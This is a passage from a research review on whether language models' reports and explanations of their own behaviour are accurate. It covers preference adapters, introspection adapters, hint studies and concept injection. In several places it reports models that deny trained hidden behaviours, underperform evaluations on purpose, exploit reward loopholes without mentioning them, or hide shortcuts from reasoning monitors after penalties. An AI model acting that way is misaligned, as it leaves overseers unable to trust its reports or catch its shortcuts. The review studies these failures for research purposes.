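Here δₖ is the component's own output at step k before scaling. The factor gₖ is the rate at which the remaining gap between the model's current predictions and those of the fully adapted model changes as the component's contribution grows. A component that does a lot to close the gap gets a large negative score. The researchers did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two long lists of scores, u and v. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

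s = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and around 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. In the models with accurate reports, layer 38 was the most important layer for both choosing and reporting. In the others, the most important layer was 38 for reporting but 49 for choosing, so their reports depended on a part of the adapter that had less effect on their choices.

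Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also checked them directly. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect on the other task this restored. In the models with accurate reports, restoring the same share of the effect took 8 to 12 times fewer matrices. Randomly chosen matrices also restored more of the effect in these models. This is consistent with the two tasks sharing weights widely, but it also means part of the advantage doesn't depend on the ranking.

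The comparison between groups is confounded because every model with accurate reports was built on the step-3,000 adapter and every other model on the step-1,000 adapter. Differences between the adapters that are unrelated to report accuracy could also affect attribution similarity. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by using only the step-1,000 adapter, whose reports were much better for some of its 100 characters than for others. They checked whether attribution similarity was higher for the characters with better reports. The correlation was 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. It accounts for about 4% of the variation, and they describe it as no more than a "sign of life".

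Attribution similarity can't establish whether an individual model's reports are accurate either, because the two groups' scores overlap. Their standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen model with accurate reports would outscore a randomly chosen model without them about 82% of the time. The researchers think a high score is good evidence of an accurate report, but a low score is only weak evidence against one. They also note that a model with accurate reports and a low score might produce those reports through a process unrelated to its choices.

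These results all concern adapters and preferences that can be written as a weighted sum of separate attributes. Someone might mind noise only in a hotel near the centre, which a list of five weights can't express. A model with such a preference could have perfect access to it and still fail the test, because the right answer can't be given in the required format.

### Two effects of the same training

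An accurate report about Prometheus is not necessarily a report about the model. The prompt asks how heavily "you" weighed each attribute, but the model may simply have learned that Prometheus dislikes noise and recall this as a fact about a character. The report would still be grounded if the same stored information drives the choices.

Reporting the weights would not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' strict definition, because anyone could get a decent estimate of them by running a logistic regression on the fifty choices per character. This hardly matters to a user, who usually has the model but not the data.

 

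The design has a clear advantage over earlier work because no text used to build the original model links Prometheus with a weight of −50 for noise. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on broad tendencies, such as taking the riskier of two economic options. The training examples never described the tendency, but the models could describe it afterwards. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Song, Hu and Mahowald, suggests a simple explanation for results of this kind. The text used to build the original model may already link a behaviour with descriptions of it, as when people post insecure code and others reply that it is insecure. Training on the behaviour would then make the description more likely too.

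A second worry is that, even with random weights, training might change the behaviour and the report separately, so that the report is accurate without depending on the behaviour. Morris and Plunkett (2025) set out this worry in general form in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Betley and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the two were "two different effects of the same training data". For example, a model trained on gambles might learn both to gamble and to call itself bold, and later removing the gambling habit could leave the self-description unchanged.

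Attribution similarity helps test whether training created two separate habits, one of choosing and one of reporting. If it did, the two should depend on different weights, as they largely do in the step-1,000 models. In the later models they share weights, which makes separate habits a less likely explanation. Morris and Plunkett thought in 2025 that only experiments that insert a concept directly into a model's activations had effectively ruled out that explanation.

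### Predictions that follow a changed behaviour

Another way to tell a report from a memorised description is to change the model again and see whether the report changes too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of the reply it would give to a prompt. It was then right 49.4% of the time on new kinds of task, while a Llama model trained on the same facts about GPT-4o was right 36.6% of the time.

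They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. None of the training examples asked it to predict its own answers. On new prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The gap was wide when it predicted whether its answer would take an ethical stance (76.0% against 24.0%) and narrow when it predicted the answer's third character (24.9% against 18.3%).

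A memorised self-description would have favoured the old behaviour, so this is decent evidence that the predictions depend on the model's current state. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why the predictions update without further training, but it would also mean that the model has no record of the change. A report of learning requires comparing the current answer with the earlier one, and the model could predict the current answer correctly without being able to tell whether the earlier one was different.

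In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a very simple case. They trained Qwen3-8B to use a randomly assigned word as the first or second word of its reply to each of 500 prompts. The model then got better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be, without training on such questions. Their modest explanation is that the model learns to associate a word with a prompt, and produces that word when a question refers to the prompt.

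The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama is more open to dispute. Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection, that two models may predict each other badly just because they differ, came with an experiment. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns,

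Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

and separately asked it which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing.

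These models had no training in reporting on themselves, and Song, Hu and Mahowald accept that larger or closed models might do better. Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021), without any special training. But they compared models from different families, so the same objection applies. Neither side has compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o with a second copy trained on the same 1,000 answers from a different random start. If the second copy predicted the first model's changed behaviour just as well, the first model would have no privileged access to it.

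### A model that switches to French

Reports from ordinary fine-tuned models are often too rare to be useful, so some researchers train models to report what they have learned. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to reply in French whenever a prompt contains a rare marker, using 150 marked prompts with French replies and 350 ordinary ones in English. Without the marker, the model behaves like any other assistant.

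Their method adds a second adapter, a reporting adapter, which they train separately for each model they want to question. They first run the model on its own fine-tuning prompts P and on neutral prompts N, and take the average difference in its activations at the point where it is about to reply:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

In the formula, N in front of the sum is the number of pairs. For this model, v should contain something like "reply in French". They then train the adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour, with a penalty

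max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

that pushes the activations h towards v while the model answers. Pushing alone can make the model reply in French when it should be describing the habit in English, so a further penalty holds it to coherent English. The training answers begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which means that the "yes" carries no information. Only what comes after it can.

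To test whether the reports depend on the model's state or only on its training data, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the model at five points during training and trained a reporting adapter for each. They scored how well the model had learned the behaviour by taking how French its replies were with the marker minus how French they were without it. The score was 0.00 at step 10 and 0.26 at step 100, and the hit rate of the reports was at most 0.08 at both steps. From step 120, the score was at least 0.70 and the hit rate rose above 0.50.

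The comparison is well designed because every adapter came from the same fine-tuning data, so one that only echoed the data would have mentioned French from the start. However, it covers only one behaviour and five checkpoints. The hit rate also overstates how often the answers are right, because a question counts as a hit if any of five answers to it names the behaviour. If the answers were independent, a hit rate of 0.50 would require only 13% of them to be right.

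The same study compared this method with an older one that uses a single adapter for every model. The older adapter was perfect on some behaviours but never detected others, including this switch to French. In those cases, more than 95% of its reports confidently described a behaviour that the model didn't have. Across eight test models, such false reports made up 59% of the older adapter's reports and 29% of the new one's. Human raters put the improvement lower, at a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

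The older adapter's success also depended on how the behaviour had been trained. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the fine-tuning settings for a model that slips French phrases into English replies, the adapter's hit rate on that model fell from 1.00 to 0.10. As with Prometheus's hotels, a model's ability to report a behaviour can depend on the form in which it learned that behaviour.

### Whose knowledge the adapter reports

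Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced the older method in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to each have a known behaviour, trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own, and attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. One test used 56 models that had been trained to deny their hidden behaviours. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, and 44% using the best tool that reads a model's internals from outside.

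Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the model needs only a little help to report the information. The adapter is also identical each time, so when two models give different correct reports, the difference must come from the models.

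But the model's behaviour depends on this information, so it had to be somewhere in the model. A reporting adapter may work much like a probe that outputs sentences. It would then resemble the thermometer in Song and colleagues' thought experiment, because the model's state would cause an accurate report even though the model had no access to that state before someone added the adapter.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter looks even more like a thermometer, because the researchers measure the behaviour in the activations themselves and then train the model to keep it active while it answers. Replacing v with a random direction produces no report. Yet after full training with the settings used in the checkpoint test, the French-switching model mentioned French at least once in response to 27% of the questions without a reporting adapter. In a version built on Gemma 4, an adapter raised the rate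 from 17% to 51%. In these cases, the adapter seems to have strengthened a report that the model could already produce. Another Gemma model, which had learned to format its replies as a computer terminal session, went from 0% to 67%, so the adapter may have created the ability to report.

Training that gives a model feedback on which reports are right can add knowledge. Betley and colleagues write in a forum post on *Tell me about yourself* that models can sometimes tell they have a behaviour that depends on a trigger, but can't name the trigger by default. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for proposing triggers that work. Scores for naming the trigger rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. Some of that gain may come from knowledge the model already had but couldn't report. But a model rewarded for successful guesses can also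 discover its trigger by trial and error, as an outsider could.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens inside a model while it uses such an adapter. They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned, often for unrelated purposes, and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to make the models report the change. The final "safer" or "riskier" verdict came mainly from the original model's weights in the late layers. This suggests that the adapter relies on mechanisms already in the model, as Atkinson and colleagues also suppose. It doesn't establish whether the knowledge belongs to the model or the adapter, because those late layers work on activations that the adapter has already altered.

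A fairer test would train a second model to name the behaviour from the first model's activations, using the same labelled examples. If the second model did as well as the adapter, there would be no reason to call the report the first model's own.

Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often reports nonexistent behaviours when attached to the original model, which has none of the trained behaviours. In a separate test for models that deliberately do badly on evaluations, the adapter described this behaviour in 33.0% of its answers for two models that had it and 15.8% for comparable models that didn't. At these rates, if one model in ten had the behaviour, only about 19% of the adapter's descriptions of it would be correct.

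## Explanations of what changed an answer

When a model reports learning something in an ordinary chat, it usually names a cause. Suppose a model advises against liming a field, reads three soil chemistry papers, and then recommends lime. When the user asks why, it replies, "The second paper changed my mind." The chat shows that the answer changed, but not whether the second paper caused the change.

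To test the claim, a researcher can rerun the chat without the second paper. If y is the new answer, the effect of the paper is

E = P(y | papers 1, 2 and 3) − P(y | papers 1 and 3)

An effect near zero counts against the claim. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations, like answers, vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. Replacing the paper with a sham document would keep the context the same length.

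A removal test can also reject a true claim. Suppose the model recommends lime in 20% of runs without the second and third papers, and in 80% of runs with either or both of them. Removing only the second paper leaves the rate at 80% because the third makes the same point, even though adding the second alone would have raised the rate from 20% to 80%. Three papers allow only eight combinations, so the researcher can test them all.

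A model's explanation of its answer can name a cause that had no effect, or leave out one that did affect the answer. Researchers have mostly studied omissions, because they can put a cause in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Hints that models follow and don't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention a bias that changed their answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always option A, or prompts in which the user suggested an answer. On 13 sets of reasoning problems, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the answers the bias favoured. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the bias.

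*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested whether what models named as important actually affected their answers. In one check, a model blacked out the words it considered important, and the researchers tested whether its answer depended on them. The results varied so much between models and datasets that the paper advises against trusting self-explanations in general.

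Reasoning models write longer chains of thought, so they have more opportunity to mention a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The six kinds of hint included a suggestion from a professor and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

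Some of the switches would have happened by chance, and a model can't disclose a hint that it didn't use. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Let p be the probability that a model switches from an unhinted answer to the hinted one, q the probability that it switches to a different unhinted answer, and n the number of options. If random switches spread evenly over the options, the share of switches that the hint caused is

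α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

Suppose there are four options, p is 20% and q is 10%. The model switches to each of the two other unhinted options 5% of the time by chance, so it probably switches to the hinted one by chance at the same rate, which makes α 0.75. If the model mentions the hint in 30% of the switches, the corrected disclosure rate is 30% divided by 0.75, or 40%.

Reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems initially made Claude's reasoning mention hints more often, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six environments where using a planted loophole earned reward. The models learned to use the loopholes on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

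Planted hints are a narrow test because a model might have been trained not to dwell on a user's suggestions. That concern doesn't apply to a paper on soil chemistry, for example. The tests also stop working once models stop following the hints, since there is then no influence to disclose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem".

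### Carrying the one

Removing part of a prompt can test claims about which inputs mattered, but not claims about how the model worked something out. Testing those requires tracing the computation, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation made of many simple features, and mapped which features influenced which others as it produced an answer.

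In one of their examples, the model computed 36 + 59 along two paths. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activated features for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and adding the tens. This was partly right, because the model did combine the last digits separately. But the map showed no carrying, and the model left out the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and separately learned to do sums by predicting text.

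Removing parts of the prompt would not have exposed this. Both methods give 95 and the right answer to any other sum the model can do, so someone who believed the explanation would predict those answers correctly. If the model claimed to have learned a new method for calculating how much lime a field needs, correct answers wouldn't show that it was using that method.

In another example, the user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The real cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The map showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4. The model had worked backwards to a number that would give the suggested answer, then presented it as a step towards that answer. A researcher could run a removal test here by changing the user's 4 to another number and checking whether the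 claimed cosine changed too.

These maps describe only an approximation of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and it answered the sum without writing out any steps. But the addition example shows that a model can give a sensible account of a method it did not use, with no apparent motive to mislead.

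### Explanations that help an observer

Explanations leave things out but may still be informative. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. They used seven datasets, including medical records, staff records and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted, first without the explanation and then with it, what the model would decide about a second patient who differed in at most two respects.

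If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For instance, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and G is 0.30. A perfect explanation of a perfectly consistent model would score 1.

Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the least informative explanations to 36.5% for the most informative, or between 3.8 and 10.8 points of accuracy. It depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

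Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9% for the frontier models. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A preference for saving women predicts both choices, while the stated principle predicts only the first.

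Each model answered each question only once, so GPT-5.2's second choice could have been due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma. To estimate the effect of chance, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. That predictor's gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Chance therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

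Any sensible explanation of why a patient might have heart disease could help a predictor, so the gain alone doesn't show that an explanation is grounded. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
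| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, and the difference is statistically clear. But explanations from a model with no access to the original model's computation still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was general reasoning about the case.

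Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access. It does suggest that explanations depend partly on the model's own criteria. But the substitute explanations always came from a different model family, so Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection to comparing unlike models also applies.

### Predicting the result of a removal test

If a model says that the second paper changed its mind, it should also be able to say what it would have answered without that paper. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test this kind of prediction in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In their basic task, a model sees a prompt and an edited version and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. The researchers check the prediction by running both versions several times.

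Frontier models sometimes failed to predict that an edit would change their answer, even in very simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered a school maths problem with 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models had been given the edited text when they predicted that the edit wouldn't change their answer.

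Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about the code it would write. Without special instructions, it used a loop in two of five attempts to find the largest number in a list. The edited prompt asked for three extra variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. Opus predicted that it would add them as dummy variables and still avoid loops, but it used a loop in all five attempts.

Part of that result could be chance, because Zeng and colleagues label each version by what the model does in most runs. If a model uses a loop about half the time, that label can change between two sets of five runs even when the prompt stays the same. The 623 example is much less likely to be chance, because the model's answers hardly varied.

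A high score also doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only these overall rates. By this measure, current models had some skill, but the most capable ones didn't consistently score highest. On the basic task, several smaller models beat frontier ones.

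Reports of learning have the same problem. A model that credits its answer to whichever paper looks most relevant will often be right, because relevant papers usually affect the answer more. A fair test would compare the model's claims with those of someone who always names the paper closest to the question.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions in three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. All three improved on problems from datasets they hadn't trained on, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. But the models didn't consistently predict themselves better than other models could. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves, but a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did. Success seemed to depend at least as much on a model's general ability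 as on whether it was predicting itself.

### Old explanations and current behaviour

Researchers who train a model to explain itself usually work out the correct explanations once, before training. The training can then change how the model answers ordinary questions, so some of those explanations stop being true. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) observed such changes in models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour, and recommends scoring their predictions against what they do after training.

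Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this drift to test whether a trained model is reciting old explanations or describing itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a particular part of the prompt. Across three tasks, that part was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction that affected how kindly the model judged people's behaviour in Reddit posts, or a description of the user that could affect whether the model refused a request.

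Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it. The model is then trained to say that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, that explanation has become false. If it says instead that removing the hint would not change its answer, it is describing its current behaviour rather than reciting the explanation from training.

The result depended on a penalty for drift. The training minimised

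L = L_explanation + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is the error on the explanations. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence between p₀, the original model's probabilities for its ordinary answers, and p, the current model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

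With the penalty, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the old behaviour its training material came from. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time on hints, 82% on Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better. Before any training, the model's explanations were correct only 14 to 18% of the time, even when it had examples to follow.

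Tying a model to its old behaviour with a penalty helps it describe its new behaviour. Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because the penalty keeps most of the training explanations true of the current model. The model can then get them right by reusing the computation that produces its answers, and it keeps doing so in the cases where its behaviour has changed. If too many of the explanations are false of the current model, this method fails too often and the model imitates the explanations instead. During training on hints, the model's behaviour matched the original's about 86% of the time with the penalty and 54% without it.

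A simpler explanation would be that the drifted model had become easier to explain. *Strangers to Themselves* found something similar on one test, where fine-tuning made models more typical and so improved even a predictor that never consulted them. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by training a fresh copy of Qwen on the drifted model's explanations. The copy explained the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the drifted model explained the original and worse than the drifted model explained itself. The copy had plenty of training and still did not match the drifted model's reports about itself, so this is better evidence of privileged access than a comparison between different model families.

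### How much the explanations must agree

Guo and colleagues tested how accurate the training explanations have to be by regenerating them at every step, so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were random alternatives. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or less agreed, the model's explanations matched neither well.

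The 70% threshold is less informative than it looks. The correct explanations in this experiment came from the current model, so simple imitation would also favour its current behaviour. Both scores also collapsed below the threshold, so 70% may just be the share of good examples the model needs to learn the task at all.

The threshold also doesn't hold in another of their experiments. They replaced Qwen's explanations with ones derived from Llama-3.1-8B, while still penalising drift from Qwen's original behaviour. The two models' explanations agreed on only 53% of questions, and the trained model's behaviour stayed about 55% similar to Llama's. The trained model's explanations still matched its own behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's errors may do less damage than random ones because they follow a pattern. The threshold experiment also used a learning rate five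 times as high, which may explain part of the difference.

Guo and colleagues also report results that don't fit their account. Higher learning rates made the model drift further but widened the advantage for current behaviour. Training with small adapters removed the advantage, even though the model drifted less than when they trained all the weights. They conclude that agreement matters but other factors do too.

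### Copying activations between questions

If the model reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them, interfering with one should affect the other. Guo and colleagues tested this by activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. They paired questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and measured

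shift = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

Here ℓ is the output score for an answer. The shift is 0 if the copy has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the run it came from. The copying was repeated at many layers and positions, once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining.

In the model trained with the penalty, copies that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The comparison matters because the explanation prompt contains the whole question, so changes in answers and explanations would correlate somewhat even if answering and explaining used separate computations.

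The explanation is about what the model would answer without the hint, so it should also share computation with that answer. The evidence for this is weaker. Guo and colleagues found a positive correlation when they copied from a question where the hint mattered to one where it didn't, but not when they copied in the other direction. They can't explain the difference, though they note that the two prompts share less text in this version, which makes the measurement noisier.

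They also taught the model new behaviour without explanations of it, using multiple-choice questions about invented science. The model then correctly explained the effect of hints 90.5% of the time on these questions and 79.8% of the time on similar questions it had never seen. When other training made it more inclined to agree with users, its explanations changed accordingly.

Like the predictions of Binder and colleagues' models, these explanations describe only the model's current behaviour. To find out what changed, a developer could ask an earlier saved copy of the model the same question and compare the two explanations.

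### A search that doesn't need its reasons

AI agents often write down why they did something and pass the note to the next step. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) tested whether such notes have any effect. Their models played Contexto, a game in which players guess a hidden word and each guess gets a rank based on how similarly the two words are used. The hidden word itself has rank 1. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm kept the five best sets of guesses, and a model produced variations on them. With each new set, the model reported its chance of reaching the top 100 and gave a reason for its choice.

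In the first test, Qwen3-14B solved all 25 games with the self-reports and all 25 with them switched off. The number of rounds (p = 0.82) and guesses (p = 0.78) did not differ detectably, although a sample of 25 pairs of games could easily miss a small difference.

The model wrote its guesses before its reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced them. But the prompt for the next variation included the reason, so it could have influenced the next guess. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps with the real reason, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length, or nothing. The real reason didn't detectably improve the next guess. Compared with filler, for example, the estimated difference was zero, with a 95% interval from 242 ranks better to 138 ranks worse.

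An improvement of 242 ranks would matter little for a guess ranked 50,000th but a lot for one ranked 300th, so the test doesn't rule out a useful effect late in a game. The researchers also report that the first guess matched the one made with the real reason in about 15 to 16% of replays, whichever replacement they used. Their main results don't show how often two replays with the real reason match each other. If that rate were 40%, the reason would strongly affect the choice of word.

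The models' reported chances of success were far too high. Qwen reported an average chance of 47.7%, but only 10.0% of its guesses reached the top 100. Google's Gemma-4 12B reported an average of 75.3% and succeeded 12.3% of the time. The algorithm selected for good guesses, and Pan and colleagues found no sign that it also favoured accurate reports.

Pan and colleagues tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in a single word game, where the models gave reasons after making each decision. An agent that writes a plan before it acts may well depend on that plan. But a log of reasons isn't evidence that they guided any decisions, and disabling the reasons is an easy way to test whether they did.

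### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's explanations less open. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking shortcuts without writing about them.

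Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

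If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so most of the missing words probably have another explanation. The model may have mentioned its shortcuts more briefly, or stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

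In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in Google's run. The comparison matters because Chen and colleagues' models rarely mentioned their loopholes even though nothing had penalised their reasoning. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

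Models differ in how well they can control that writing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability that was created after Google released the model. A developer who suspects silent shortcuts can still run a removal test, which means closing the loophole and checking whether the model's score falls. This works because the test doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself.

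## Changes inserted directly into a model's activations

A removal test changes the text or the task, so a model can respond to the difference by reading. Researchers can rule this out by leaving the text unchanged, adding a known pattern to the model's activations, and asking the model whether it notices anything. They know the right answer because they made the change.

### How to inject a concept

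Lindsey calls this method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He started with 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust" and "constellations". For each word c, he asked a Claude model to talk about it, recorded the activations h_c at one layer just before the reply began, and subtracted the average for other words:

v_c = h_c − mean(h_other)

The subtraction removes whatever all the prompts have in common, so the concept vector v_c should mostly represent the meaning of the word.

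In the test itself, the prompt explained that an experimenter could inject "thoughts" into the model's network and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. From the line break before that question to the end of the reply, Lindsey changed the activations to

h′ = h + α · v_c

where α is the strength of the injection. The best results came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with a strength of 2 or 4. Weaker injections usually went unreported. With much stronger ones, the word took over. A model injected with "vegetables" wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and one injected with "dust" described a tiny speck.

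### What counted as detection

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim a detection, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by noticing the concept in its own output. In one reply to a late-layer injection, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer.

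Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best setting, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the nine released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

If a researcher ran 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and Opus 4.1 performed at exactly these rates, all 20 of its claims to detect an injection would be right, but 80 of its 180 denials would be wrong. A claim from this model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial does little to rule one out.

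Among the other models, more capable ones were not reliably better at detection. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals, and some of these often raised false alarms. Base models, which have no assistant training, never had more successes than false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detection was best when a model answered as its trained assistant character, and they attribute the ability largely to assistant training. All the Claude models in Lindsey's study are now more than a year old.

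### Models that say yes to everything

An injection might push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection can't reveal this bias, because the injection itself would cause it. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the injections didn't make it say "yes" more often.

He also considered a subtler shortcut, in which a model strongly inclined to write about dust might claim a detection to get an opening to do so. When he changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of 50 injections.

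Small models fail the first of these checks. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and also whether the Moon is made of green cheese. For each question they measured how far the injection raised the model's output score ℓ for "Yes" relative to "No":

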